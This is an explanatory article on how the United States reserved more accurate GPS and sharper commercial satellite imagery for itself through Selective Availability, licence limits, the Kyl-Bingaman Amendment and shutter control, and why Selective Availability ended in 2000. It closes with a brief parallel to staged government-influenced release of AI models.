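# How the United States reserved better GPS and satellite imagery for itself, why it stopped, and what that suggests for AI

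## What did the United States keep for itself in GPS and satellite imagery?

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a constellation of satellites whose radio signals let a receiver anywhere on Earth work out its position and the time. The US government owns the system, the US Space Force runs it, and anyone may use the open signal for free. Commercial satellite imagery comes from private companies that put cameras in orbit and sell the pictures. American companies need a federal licence to do this. *Commercial Space Remote Sensing and Its Role in National Security*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the licensing framework to a 1992 act of Congress.

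GPS and satellite imagery have military as well as civilian uses. The signal that guides a fishing boat home can also guide a weapon, and a satellite image of a road can show military vehicles on it. For years the United States therefore kept a reserved tier, a better grade of a capability that a government holds for itself or for users it approves, while others get a lesser grade or none. From 1990 to 2000 it deliberately worsened the GPS signal that civilians received, and for decades its licences limited how sharp an image American companies could sell.

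### How a GPS receiver finds its position

A GPS receiver measures its distance from a satellite by timing the satellite's signal. Each satellite transmits its own code, a sequence of ones and zeros, and the receiver stores a copy. The receiver shifts its copy in time until it matches the incoming code, and the size of the shift is the signal's travel time. In an example from *Decoding the GPS Signal*, by the research consortium UNAVCO, a shift of 70 milliseconds multiplied by the speed of light gives a distance of about 21,000 kilometres.

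One such distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. A second satellite adds another sphere, and the two spheres meet in a circle. A third sphere cuts that circle at two points. The receiver can usually discard one of them because it may be thousands of kilometres above the ground, according to the European Space Agency's *How does it work?*

Three satellites would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. It does not, and light covers 300 metres in a microsecond, so a small timing error ruins the result. What the receiver actually measures for each satellite is

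measured distance = true distance + *c* × *b*

where *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the error of the receiver's own clock. The error *b* is the same for every satellite. That leaves four unknowns (three coordinates and *b*), and a fourth satellite supplies the fourth equation.

An error in a satellite's clock affects only that satellite's distance, so it does not drop out in this way. A clock that is wrong by a third of a microsecond makes that distance wrong by about 100 metres. The receiver also has to know where each satellite was when it transmitted, which it learns from data in the signal. Whoever runs the satellites therefore controls how accurately everyone else can navigate. Selective Availability (SA), the deliberate degradation of the civilian signal, worked by disturbing both the satellites' clocks and the orbit data they broadcast.

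### The two grades of GPS

GPS has two grades of service. The Standard Positioning Service is open to everyone. The Precise Positioning Service is for users who hold cryptographic keys, mainly the armed forces of the United States and its allies, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Global Positioning System Precise Positioning Service Performance Standard* (2007).

The civilian and military grades of GPS rest on different codes. Civilians got the coarse/acquisition code, on one radio frequency. Military receivers could also use the precision code, which the satellites send on two frequencies and normally encrypt. The upper atmosphere delays the two frequencies by different amounts, so a receiver that picks up both can measure the delay and remove it. The codes also differ in length. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) explains that the coarse code repeats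 every millisecond and has only about a thousand possible alignments, so a receiver can try them all in a fraction of a second. The precision code repeats once a week and has roughly 6 trillion, so a receiver needs to know roughly where in the week's sequence to look. Military receivers traditionally got this information by locking on to the coarse code first.

The designers expected these differences alone to make the military code accurate to 10 metres and the civilian code accurate to 100. Tests with the first satellites showed a much smaller gap, as the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) recounts. In the late 1970s, a report by the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilians to an accuracy of 300 to 500 metres. The Pentagon at first specified 500 metres for the open service, then changed the figure to 100 in 1983. Because the civilian signal was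 more accurate than planned, the military had to degrade it deliberately. It did so with SA, which it activated on 25 March 1990.

Accounts of the period often compare the civilian 100 metres with a military 16 metres, but these official specifications measure different things. About 95 percent of civilian position fixes fall within 100 metres horizontally, while only half of military fixes fall within 16 metres in three dimensions. A limit that covers 95 percent of fixes is usually wider than one that covers half, so dividing 100 by 16 exaggerates the military's lead. The lead still mattered, because an error of 100 metres can put a ship on the wrong side of a channel marker.

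The government ended Selective Availability (SA) in May 2000, but a separate measure, encryption of the precise service, remains in place. The official *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) said that civilian receivers should be as accurate as military ones under normal conditions, but that military GPS still had other advantages. By 2018, a well-designed civilian receiver was accurate to within 3 metres horizontally 95 percent of the time, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Standard* (2020).

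### What sharpness means in a satellite image

The usual measure of an image's sharpness is its ground sample distance (GSD), which Penn State's *Resolution* defines as the length on the ground of one side of a square pixel. A smaller GSD means a sharper image. Licences state their limits in GSD, and a seemingly small change in the number may alter the picture a great deal.

Seen from above, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 8.1 square metres. Each pixel covers an area of GSD², so the car fills 8.1 divided by GSD² pixels, and halving the GSD quadruples the count. At a GSD of 2 metres, the car is a smudge of about 2 pixels. At 0.5 metres it fills about 32, roughly nine by four, which is enough to show its shape. At 0.25 metres it fills about 130.

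The count indicates how much detail an analyst has to work with, but it doesn't guarantee that the analyst can recognise an object. The trade paper SpaceNews explained in 2014 that 50-centimetre imagery can distinguish objects of that size or larger, which is a fair rough guide. Verhoeven, in *Resolving some spatial resolution issues*, says it is a common misconception that a viewer can recognise everything a metre wide in a 1-metre image. An object one pixel across appears as a dot. Recognising a larger one also depends on contrast, shadow and knowing what to expect.

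The clearest evidence of a reserved tier in commercial imagery is a footnote in the American company GeoEye's 2008 fact sheet for its GeoEye-1 satellite. The fact sheet advertised black-and-white images at 0.41 metres, but the footnote reserved this resolution for the US government and any foreign governments it might designate. Other customers would get the same images resampled to 0.5 metres, because GeoEye's licence forbade commercial sales of anything finer. The car covers 48 pixels at 0.41 metres and 32 at 0.5 metres.

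That gap is small, and the government's main advantage always came from its own spy satellites rather than from the licence. Their exact performance is secret, but RF Globalnet (2025), a trade publication, reports an estimate of about 10 centimetres per pixel, which would put some 800 pixels on the same car. The government used the licensing rules to keep the finest detail from commercial cameras from the public, but it didn't need those rules to withhold images from its own satellites.

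### Three forms of restriction

"Restricted" covers three different arrangements here, and they work on different people.

With SA, the government degraded a public signal that it broadcast from its own satellites, so it needed nobody's cooperation. But it could only apply SA worldwide, so withholding accuracy from an enemy also meant withholding it from every American boat, aircraft and surveyor without the keys.

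A resolution limit is a condition in a private company's licence. The company may take and keep sharper images than the limit allows, but it may not sell them at full quality to ordinary customers. The limit binds only companies under US jurisdiction. For a long time that was enough to cover most of the imagery that mattered, because the United States had what The National (2026) describes as a near-monopoly over much of the world's most detailed commercial imagery. The limit's effect depends on foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can already get an equal product from suppliers outside US control.

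Withholding limits access to images of a particular place or period, sometimes regardless of how sharp they are. The legal power to do this is called shutter control. New Space Economy's *Censorship and Commercial Earth Observation* (2026) defines it as government authority to interrupt or limit a company's normal imaging operations. For example, a company that normally sells its satellite images openly may have to stop imaging a war zone. The government can also ask companies to withhold images, and in 2026 American companies did so at its request.

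### Who the restrictions protected

The common summary that the United States kept the best for itself fits Selective Availability (SA) and the general limits on image resolution fairly well, if "itself" includes its friends. Allied forces had keys to the precise GPS service, and GeoEye's licence allowed exceptions for foreign governments that the US government chose.

The limit on images of Israel is hard to describe as something the United States kept for itself. Under the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1996, American companies may not sell images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from commercial sources, which in practice means foreign ones. *Satellite Imagery and the Palestine-Israel Exception*, an essay critical of the law from the Palestinian policy network Al-Shabaka, quotes Senator Jon Kyl's argument for the measure, that detailed images could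 harm Israel's national security. The United States has no equivalent rule for its own territory, as Matt Korda, an imagery analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out to NPR (2023). A spokesperson for the licensing agency told Quartz, in *The US restricts sales of satellite images over just one state—Israel*, that no other country has a standing limit of this kind in US law.

The text of the law, *Prohibition on Collection and Release of Detailed Satellite Imagery Relating to Israel*, also suggests that it was not meant to preserve an American lead. One clause restricts what agencies may license, and the other bars agencies from declassifying or releasing images of Israel sharper than those already on sale. A law meant to preserve an American lead would hardly need the second clause, since the government could always choose to keep its own pictures secret. American agencies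 still saw Israel more sharply than the public could, but as a side effect. For more than two decades, the limit for images of Israel was 2 metres. While the general limit was 0.5 metres, an American company could sell an image with 32 pixels on a car in Amman but only 2 on the same car in Tel Aviv.

Different parts of the government also made these decisions. The Defense Department ran SA, and the President ended it on the Defense Secretary's recommendation, according to the U.S. government's *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A* (2000). The Commerce Department issues imaging licences, but when the company DigitalGlobe asked to sell sharper pictures, the request went to the White House, which consulted the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies before the limit moved to 0.25 metres in 2014. New Commerce rules in 2020 removed most operating restrictions, including resolution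 limits, according to the department's announcement, which a British industry body reposted as *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*. For imagery of Israel, Congress set the principle and left Commerce to determine what foreign companies sell, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) explains.

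| Restriction | Dates | What the public got | What the government had | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | March 1990 to May 2000, with a pause from September 1990 to July 1991 | Positions within about 100 m, 95% of the time | The encrypted service, specified at 16 m (half of fixes, in three dimensions) | Defense Department; the President ended it |
| General resolution limits | 0.5 m until June 2014, then 0.25 m; most limits gone under the 2020 rules | Images no sharper than the limit | Commercial images at full sharpness, and its own spy satellites | Commerce Department, with Defense, State, the intelligence agencies and the White House |
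| Kyl-Bingaman limit | Since 1996: 2 m for over two decades, 0.4 m since 2020 | Images of Israel no sharper than those on sale elsewhere | Its own satellites, but no right to release sharper images | Congress; Commerce sets the figure |
| Shutter control | A standing power, in force for as long as an order lasts | Few or no new images of the area | Its own satellites | The government, through the company's licence |

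People now compare these cases with AI because the US government has begun to influence who gets a new model first. In June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI opened a new model to a small group of trusted partners before wider release (Fortune, 2026). Porteous and Kaplan drew the parallel with Selective Availability that September, but acknowledged that AI, unlike GPS, has no single programme office or chokepoint through which a government could control it.

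## How did Selective Availability degrade civilian GPS, and how did users get round it?

Selective Availability (SA) began with the discovery that the civilian signal was more accurate than planned. In the 1970s the programme office tested a low-cost receiver for the civilian code and found that it was accurate to within 20 to 30 metres, instead of the expected 100. Pace, Frost, Lachow and colleagues (1995) recount this in *The Global Positioning System: Assessing National Policies*, a RAND Corporation study for the White House. The Defense Department then asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the National Security Council and others to help set a policy on how much accuracy the public should have, and this work led to SA.

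The limit was eventually set at 100 metres, so SA restored an error that the engineers had expected anyway. The military first called the technique "accuracy denial" and renamed it when civil use began to grow in the late 1980s, according to the trade magazine Aviation Today.

### Where the errors entered

Engineers call a receiver's raw measurement of its distance from a satellite a pseudorange, because it contains clock errors as well as real distance. The simple version of the equation has only the receiver's own clock error in it. A fuller version, for satellite number *i*, is

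measured distance*ᵢ* = true distance*ᵢ* + *c* × *b* − *c* × *s*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ

where *c* is the speed of light, *b* is the error of the receiver's clock, *s*ᵢ is the error of that satellite's clock, and *d*ᵢ collects everything else, such as delay in the atmosphere and noise in the receiver. The minus sign is there because a satellite clock that runs ahead stamps the signal with too late a time. The signal then seems to have travelled for less time than it did, and the distance comes out too short.

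The first of SA's two manipulations, which engineers called dither, changed *s*ᵢ by deliberately adding a varying error to the satellites' clocks. The National Research Council put the typical resulting distance error at 24 metres, which corresponds to a clock error of 80 billionths of a second.

Dither worked only because each satellite's clock wandered differently. If all the clocks had been wrong by the same amount, the term *c* × *s* would have been identical in every equation, and the receiver would have absorbed it into *b*, giving the user the wrong time but the right position. According to the textbook *Global Positioning Systems, Inertial Navigation, and Integration*, the operators could produce dither either by varying the frequency of the signal itself or by tampering with the clock correction that each satellite broadcasts.

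The second manipulation, epsilon, falsified the orbit data. To turn distances into a position, the receiver solves

true distance*ᵢ* = √[(*X*ᵢ − *x*)² + (*Y*ᵢ − *y*)² + (*Z*ᵢ − *z*)²]

where *x*, *y* and *z* are the receiver's unknown coordinates. *X*ᵢ, *Y*ᵢ and *Z*ᵢ are the satellite's coordinates, which the receiver calculates from the broadcast data. With false orbit data, the receiver draws its sphere around the wrong point.

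The effect of false orbit data depends on the direction of the error. If the data put the satellite 24 metres too far away, the receiver's calculation is off by 24 metres, just as with an 80-nanosecond clock error. If they put it 100 metres to one side, the distance to a satellite 21,000 kilometres away changes by only a quarter of a millimetre.

Better civilian equipment did not help much. The National Research Council explained that SA affected every kind of measurement a receiver could make, whether from the civilian code, the military code or the underlying radio wave. SA therefore also degraded military receivers that could not remove it.

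### Who could remove the errors

The wandering looked random to civilians, but it followed a code, and authorised users could remove it, according to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points* from 2000. The National Research Council reported that a security module in military receivers removed both the clock and orbit errors completely. Without a valid key, the same receiver performed like a civilian one.

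Some civilians did get keys. Pace and colleagues list the Coast Guard, the Forest Service, NASA and the National Science Foundation among the agencies that had applied for and received access. For private organisations, a 1989 Senate report set three tests: access had to serve the national interest, the user had to lack any other reasonable way to get the same capability, and the user had to meet the security rules. A particular firm might pass these tests, but they ruled out a product for the general public.

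Users could reduce the SA error by staying in one place and averaging many position fixes, but the way the operators varied SA made this slow. According to the *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Signal Specification* (1995), the official statement of what civilians could expect, a stationary receiver's horizontal position drifted by about 1 metre per second on average. The difference between two fixes grew with the time between them for about four minutes, then levelled off, so averaging fixes taken closer together removed less of the error.

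Fixes from the same minute therefore shared much of their error, so averaging them helped little. Fixes four minutes apart had largely unrelated errors, and averaging *N* unrelated errors divides the typical error by √*N*. A receiver needed about 25 such fixes to reduce its error from 100 metres to 20, which took 25 × 4 = 100 minutes. Reaching 10 metres took 100 fixes and almost seven hours. Waiting that long was perhaps practical for a surveyor beside a marker, but not for a ship entering a harbour.

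### How the errors added up to 100 metres

The National Research Council's estimates, which Pace and colleagues reproduced, show how much each source contributed to the error in a single distance measurement. The figures are standard deviations in metres, except in the last row.

| Source of error | Civilian, SA on | Civilian, SA off | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | 24.0 | 0 | 0 |
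| Ionosphere (charged upper atmosphere) | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.01 |
| Lower atmosphere | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary clock and orbit errors | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Receiver noise | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Reflected signals | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Combined distance error | 25.3 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Horizontal position error, about 95% of fixes | 101.2 | 32.5 | 16.4 |

Errors from independent sources partly offset one another, so the combined figure is the square root of the sum of their squares. Getting from there to a position takes two more steps. The first is to multiply by a geometry factor, which measures how far the arrangement of the satellites magnifies distance errors. Satellites spread widely across the sky give a low factor, and satellites bunched together give a high one. The second is to multiply by 2, because about 95 percent of fixes fall within twice the typical error. With the council's geometry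 factor of 2.0, the civilian result is

25.3 × 2.0 × 2 = 101.2 metres

which is almost exactly the official limit.

Because the squares of the errors add up, SA made the other errors nearly irrelevant. It accounts for 576 of the 642 square metres in the civilian total, or about 90 percent. A civilian receiver that removed the ionospheric error entirely would have reduced the combined distance error only from 25.3 metres to 24.4, and the position error from 101 metres to 97.

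Other inputs can produce nearly the same answer. With a geometry factor of 1.5, a distance error of 32 metres gives 96 metres, and an error of 7 metres gives 21. The 7 metres is sound, because the U.S. Department of Defense estimated in its October 2001 performance standard that an ordinary civilian receiver had an average distance error of 7.3 metres on one day in June 2000. The 32 metres is harder to support, because in the 1995 specification it is the typical east–west error in a receiver's position, which satellite geometry has already magnified.

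Three months of data from the government's monitoring stations showed typical errors of 32 metres east–west and 31 metres north–south. Together these make a typical horizontal error of about 45 metres. Doubling that to compare it with the official limit gives 89 metres, so in practice civilians were getting slightly better accuracy than the promised 100 metres.

### The measurement at Erlanger

The National Geodetic Survey, the federal agency that maintains the country's surveying reference points, took a full day of data from a fixed GPS station at Erlanger, Kentucky, on 1 May 2000, just before SA ended, and again on 3 May, just after. The station recorded a position every 30 seconds. According to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, 95 percent of the positions fell within a radius of 45.0 metres with SA on and 6.3 metres with it off, which reduced the area of the circle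 by a factor of about 50.

The 45 metres at Erlanger is compatible with the official limit of 100 metres, because the limit was a promise for any point on Earth and Erlanger was a single site on a single day. The National Research Council also based its calculation on a receiver that uses only four satellites. A receiver that uses all the satellites in view usually has better geometry, and a geometry factor slightly below 1 would produce the Erlanger result.

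The 6.3 metres is probably better than most civilian receivers achieved, because the station's receiver picked up both GPS frequencies and corrected for the ionosphere, which most could not do. The correction made little difference while SA was on, as the calculation above shows, but a large one afterwards. The sevenfold improvement at Erlanger therefore probably overstates what ordinary users gained from the end of SA alone. In the National Research Council's estimates, the improvement is about threefold.

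A different receiver gave a similar result in the first few hours without SA, recording a circular error of 2.8 metres. Circular error usually means the radius containing half of the fixes. By the military's conversions, the radius containing 95 percent of them is about 2.4 times as large, which would be just under 7 metres here.

### Why the published figures differ

Official documents and trade articles give many different figures for civilian accuracy with and without SA, mostly because the figures measure different things.

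| Figure | What it describes | Share of fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Official limit with SA on | 95% |
| 45.0 m | Measured at Erlanger with SA on | 95% |
| 33 m | Defense Department's cautious 2001 estimate for an ordinary receiver | 95% |
| 30 m | Pentagon's estimate, before 2000, of the civilian code without SA | 95% |
| 12.5 m | The same estimate, stated differently | 50% |
| 13 m | 2001 standard, counting only errors from the satellites, world average | 95% |
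| 10 to 20 m | Aviation Today, after SA ended | Not stated |
| About 8 m | Defense Department's model of an ordinary receiver in June 2000, world average | 95% |
| 6.3 m | Measured at Erlanger with SA off | 95% |

The National Research Council reported that the Pentagon expected the civilian code without SA to be accurate to about 12.5 metres for half of all fixes, or 30 metres for 95 percent of them. The 100-metre figure for the code with SA covers 95 percent of fixes, so comparing it with 12.5 metres exaggerates the effect of SA. Comparing it with the military figure of 16 metres exaggerates the military's lead in the same way.

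Around 2000, official guidance often gave 20 metres as a rough figure for the error users might expect. The formal 2001 standard gave 13 metres, but it counted only errors from the satellites, because the government would not make promises about the atmosphere or other people's receivers. It also assumed that the two most important of the 24 satellites were out of service, and it allowed 36 metres at the worst site on Earth.

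The 33-metre and 8-metre figures are both for an ordinary receiver without SA, but the first is higher because the U.S. Department of Defense calculated it from poor satellite performance and a 7-metre ionospheric error in each distance. In practice, much of the ionospheric delay is common to all the satellites in view, and a receiver absorbs a common delay into its clock error *b*, just as it would absorb identical clock errors. The delay mainly affects the position when it differs sharply across the sky. This happens most near the Earth's magnetic equator, and at the worst site in the June 2000 model the error was about 19 metres.

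The end of SA therefore improved an ordinary receiver's accuracy from a little under 100 metres to roughly 10, in most places and at most times. Accuracy has improved further since. In late 2020 the largest 95 percent horizontal error among the stations in one worldwide network was 4.28 metres, at Bogotá, according to the FAA's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Analysis Report* (2021).

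### How differential GPS cancelled the errors

Users who needed better than 100 metres did not have to wait for 2000. SA gave the same false clock and the same false orbit to everyone, so a receiver that already knew where it was could measure the errors and pass them on. This is differential GPS, and it works as follows:

1. An operator sets up a receiver, the reference station, at a point that surveyors have measured precisely.
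2. The station calculates how far away each satellite ought to be, using its own known position and the broadcast orbit. It subtracts the distance that it actually measures. The difference is the correction for that satellite.
3. A transmitter broadcasts the corrections.
4. A user's receiver adds each correction to its own measurement of the same satellite, then works out its position in the usual way.

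Satellite clock errors cancel completely. Suppose a satellite's clock is 80 nanoseconds slow, so every receiver on Earth measures a distance 24 metres too long. A station 21,000,000 metres from the satellite measures 21,000,024 and broadcasts a correction of −24. A boat 20,960,000 metres from the satellite measures 20,960,024, adds −24, and gets the correct distance. The boat's distance from the station makes no difference. An error in the station's own clock shifts all the corrections equally, and the boat's receiver absorbs that shift into *b*.

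The correction has to be fresh, however, because the clock error keeps changing. Under the 1995 specification, SA could change a measured distance by as much as 2 metres per second. At that rate, a correction 10 seconds old would be wrong by 20 metres. Stations therefore broadcast the rate of change as well, so that the user's receiver could project the correction forward. What remained was the error from acceleration, meaning changes in the rate itself:

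remaining error = ½ × acceleration × (age of correction)²

The specification limited the error's acceleration to 8 millimetres per second squared for 95 percent of the time, with a maximum of 19. At 8, a correction projected forward at a constant rate is wrong by 0.4 metres after 10 seconds, 3.6 metres after 30 and 14 metres after a minute. At 19, it is wrong by 34 metres after a minute. Users who wanted accuracy of a metre or two therefore needed a new correction every 10 or 20 seconds. After SA ended, errors from the satellites typically changed by less than a millimetre per second, so a minute-old correction would have been wrong by only about 6 centimetres, even without projection.

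False orbits cancel less well as the user moves away from the station, because the two look at the satellite from slightly different directions. Suppose the orbit data put a satellite 100 metres to one side of its true place. Seen from the station, this hardly changes the distance, so the correction is close to zero. From some way off, the line of sight is slightly different, and part of the sideways error now lies along it. The uncorrected part is at most about

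100 metres × (separation between user and station ÷ distance to the satellite)

For a user 100 kilometres from the station and a satellite 21,000 kilometres away, the remaining error is about 0.5 metres. At 500 kilometres from the station, it is about 2.4 metres. The false offset of 100 metres is only an illustration, but an offset of any size leaves an error that grows in proportion to the user's distance from the station.

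According to the 1995 specification, the satellite errors largely cancelled between nearby receivers. Two civilian receivers might each report a position 100 metres from the true one. But if they were within 40 kilometres of each other and used the same satellites at about the same time, the satellite errors would shift their measured relative position by no more than 1 metre, 95 percent of the time. Receiver noise could raise this to 6 metres.

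### What differential GPS could and could not do

Most published tests put the standard deviation of differential GPS at 1 to 5 metres, which corresponds to 3 to 14 metres for 95 percent of fixes, according to Pace and colleagues. SA gave users a reason to buy correction equipment, and with it they got better accuracy than the National Research Council estimated the civilian signal would have had without SA. The corrections removed most of the ionospheric delay and the ordinary clock errors as well as SA.

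Surveyors got more precise positions by measuring the radio wave that carries the code. One element of the civilian code is about 300 metres long, while each wave is about 20 centimetres long, so matching the wave gives a much finer measurement. The receivers also have to work out how many whole waves lie between them and the satellite, which is difficult because every wave looks the same. With good equipment at both ends of a fast data link, this method gives positions accurate to within a few centimetres.

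For the method to work, the user and the station had to receive signals from the same satellites, which restricted the range to about 500 or 600 kilometres. The simplest version assumed that they were within 100 to 200 kilometres of each other. The user also had to receive the broadcast. High-frequency signals travel roughly in straight lines, so a missile flying 100 metres above the ground can receive a signal from a ground transmitter only within about 40 kilometres. Lower frequencies reach further, especially over water.

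Cost was another obstacle, as the extra equipment typically cost several hundred dollars in 1995. Pace and colleagues mention hikers, fishermen and scientists in the field as people who might want better accuracy but roamed too widely for the corrections to be practical. SA still limited the accuracy available to these users, as the Pentagon intended.

Civilians could also use Russia's GLONASS, a similar satellite system that had no deliberate degradation and was somewhat more accurate for them than GPS with SA on. But only 19 of its planned 24 satellites were working in April 1995, and political and financial uncertainty in Russia made it unclear when the system would be complete. Some civilian users accepted GLONASS as a supplement to GPS, but Pace and colleagues found that they did not see it as an alternative.

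### Federal agencies that corrected the signal

By the mid-1990s private companies were selling GPS corrections, and the US government ran correction systems of its own while it was still degrading the signal. The National Research Council found that commercial and government systems together routinely gave accuracy approaching 1 metre in the United States and most populated parts of the world.

The Coast Guard built a network of radio beacons near harbours and major waterways. Official guidance gave its accuracy as 1 to 3 metres. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned a larger system for aircraft, the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS). In 1995 the council expected these two systems and another from the Army Corps of Engineers to cover the entire United States and some territory beyond it. By 2000 the Coast Guard's maritime network was running, and the government was extending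 it inland for railways and roads. WAAS entered service in 2003, three years after SA ended. The Coast Guard shut down its network in the early 2020s.

WAAS uses many reference stations to deal with the problem of distance. The stations send their measurements to a central facility, which calculates separate corrections for each satellite's clock and orbit. Satellites that stay above a fixed point on the equator then broadcast these corrections over a wide area. Because the system corrects the satellite's orbit rather than the measured distance to the satellite, an aircraft can get a good position even when it is far from any single station.

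The Defense Department actively accommodated these services. It agreed with the Department of Transportation on limits to how fast SA could change a measured distance, and later explained that the limits were there specifically to restrict SA's effect on civilian differential systems. They kept the error smooth enough for other agencies to remove.

Pentagon officials defended SA by arguing that an enemy was more likely to use the plain civilian signal, which took less effort and skill than differential GPS, and that American forces could jam or destroy a local correction station in wartime. The National Research Council disagreed, because a reference station is small, takes less than an hour to install, and can transmit in ways that are hard to detect. The Pentagon's argument still implies that SA was a barrier only to unskilled users, since capable ones could get round it with some inconvenience.

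The 1989 Senate report that restricted access to keys also directed the Defense Department to prevent GPS from competing with existing civil systems that were more accurate than the open service. This gave companies that sold corrections some official protection against a better free signal. Pace and colleagues found American GPS manufacturers ambivalent about ending SA, partly because SA gave customers a reason to buy differential equipment.

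SA complicated the FAA's work on WAAS, which sends its corrections on a GPS-like signal that carries little data. The National Research Council pointed out that frequent corrections for SA would take up capacity that the FAA could have used for other information. Separately, the military code on the second frequency was encrypted, so civilian aircraft could not use it to measure the ionospheric delay. The FAA therefore needed a larger and more expensive network of ground stations to measure the delay for them.

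Some of this burden remained after SA was switched off in 2000. Aviation Today reported that the industry believed the Pentagon could still bring SA back, although the government said it did not intend to. Industry groups objected that WAAS and its receivers would therefore still need complex software to correct for SA, and manufacturers had to work out how to test and certify that software when no satellite was broadcasting the errors.

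## Why was Selective Availability switched off in 2000, and what did the military keep?

The Pentagon first turned Selective Availability (SA) off about six months after it began on 25 March 1990. Iraq had invaded Kuwait that August, and in September, as American troops gathered in the Gulf, the operators set SA to zero. They restored it on 1 July 1991, four months after the fighting ended.

### The Gulf War

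The US military turned SA off because it had too few receivers that could remove the errors. It had only 550 Manpacks, the standard military set, according to Scientific American. Each weighed 8 kilograms and cost $45,000, and troops mounted them on vehicles. The military also had about 3,500 of a commercially made set that weighed 1.8 kilograms, which soldiers called the "slugger". The National Research Council gives a higher figure of more than 10,000 civilian receivers because it counts all those the Pentagon bought during the war. Some units and individual soldiers ordered their own from the manufacturers.

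The slugger read only the civilian code, so SA would have given inaccurate positions to the American troops who carried the receiver. Tank crews and infantry relied on GPS to navigate a desert with few landmarks. The system was still incomplete, and its 16 satellites gave three-dimensional positions in the region for 18 hours a day. Air Force operators moved satellites so more would be overhead, and crews attached receivers to vehicles and helicopter instrument panels, sometimes with tape, according to the Air Force Reserve Command.

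Turning SA off gave Iraq the same accuracy. The shortage of military receivers could have been temporary, and with enough of them the Pentagon could have left SA on. But in Haiti in 1994 and 1995, many American troops again carried commercial receivers, and commanders again set SA to zero. In a 1995 review, the National Research Council and its partners called this anomalous, because the military had switched off a national security measure in the circumstances it was meant for.

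### The 1995 review

Congress had ordered that review in the defence act for fiscal year 1994. The National Research Council studied the technology, and the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments on running their programmes, studied policy and management. James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of Defense, chaired the academy's panel. In a joint report in May 1995, the two bodies recommended that the Pentagon set SA to zero immediately and deactivate it after three years. Until then, the country's top military authority would keep the right to bring it back.

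Their case rested partly on the two ways around SA, differential GPS and GLONASS. They also argued that an enemy with access to neither could still do serious damage with SA on, using a weapon accurate to 100 metres, so the military would have to jam the civilian signal in a war anyway. Jamming would stop an enemy from using GPS, even with differential corrections.

A rough calculation shows where this argument is strong and where it is weaker. Suppose that navigation is a weapon's only source of error, and that its errors follow a bell curve of equal width in every direction. If 95 percent of positions fall within *R* metres, the chance of landing within *r* metres of the target is

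chance = 1 − 0.05^((*r*/*R*)²)

If a weapon must come within 20 metres of its target, the chance that it does is about 11 percent with SA on (*R* = 100) and 74 percent with it off (*R* = 30, the review's estimate). If 100 metres is close enough, as it might be for a large base, the chance is 95 percent with SA on and almost 100 percent with it off. SA therefore gave small targets real protection, but only against an enemy who used the plain signal. An enemy who used corrections accurate to 10 metres would get a weapon within 20 metres nearly every time, whether SA was on or off.

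The review acknowledged that jamming the civilian code could also deny GPS to American troops, because most American military receivers still needed that code to find the military one. The National Research Council recommended receivers that could find the encrypted code directly, and said the technology already existed. Its committee thought the military could write the procedures and train troops to operate under jamming in less than three years, the period the committee proposed for keeping SA in reserve.

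The panel also thought SA had harmed military planning, calling it a "mental crutch" that had slowed work on better ways to deny GPS to an enemy. SA also made foreign governments reluctant to depend on a system whose accuracy the Pentagon could change at will, and gave them a reason to build their own. The committee wrote that turning SA off might "forestall the development of rival satellite navigation systems".

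### The 1996 directive

The Clinton administration had begun its own review of GPS policy in early 1995. The debate took nearly a year and was often contentious, according to Weeden (2025), a policy analyst at The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the government on space systems. The Pentagon saw the Federal Aviation Administration's planned correction system as a threat to national security, while the Department of Transportation wanted it for air safety.

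The resulting presidential directive, the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), dated 28 March, stated an intention to end SA "within a decade", while giving the armed forces time and resources to prepare. This gave the Pentagon a much longer deadline than the three years the reviewers had proposed. From 2000, the President would decide each year whether to continue SA, based on an assessment by the Secretary of Defense.

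The directive also told the Pentagon to maintain the Precise Positioning Service, the encrypted grade of GPS, and to find ways of preventing hostile use of GPS "without unduly disrupting or degrading civilian uses". SA could not meet that condition because it made every civilian receiver less accurate. The Pentagon's programme to develop alternatives became known as Navigation Warfare.

The US GPS Industry Council welcomed the policy, saying that international customers could now invest with confidence, FlightGlobal reported. The magazine expected SA to end in four to ten years, and it ended in four.

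### How the decision was made

Arthur Money, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for communications and intelligence, described the process at the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) on 1 May. In December 1998 he had asked the Joint Staff, which serves the country's senior military officers, to plan the end of SA. Working groups from the four services, the intelligence agencies and other bodies studied the question for 14 months. Their report reached him on 17 February 2000 and recommended setting SA to zero.

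A declassified file from the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) documents the remaining steps. Defense Secretary William Cohen sent his recommendation to the White House on 26 April. Two days later the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, and the science adviser, Neal Lane, put it to Clinton in a two-page secret memo, and he approved it the same day. His order gave the Pentagon about ten hours, starting at one minute after midnight Greenwich time on 2 May (still the evening of 1 May in Washington), to set SA to zero on every satellite.

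The government's public and private explanations overlap but are not identical.

| Possible cause | Public statements, 1 May 2000 | Secret memo to Clinton, 28 April 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| SA had little military value left | Ending it would have minimal impact on security | Cohen found that SA had minimal military utility |
| The military could deny GPS in one region | Named, and described as the one condition | Named |
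| Civilian and commercial benefits | Named | Named |
| Corrections had made SA pointless | Not given as a reason | Not given as a reason |
| Europe's planned Galileo system | An official said it was not really a driver | Named as a hoped-for benefit |
| Russia's GLONASS | Not named | Not named |
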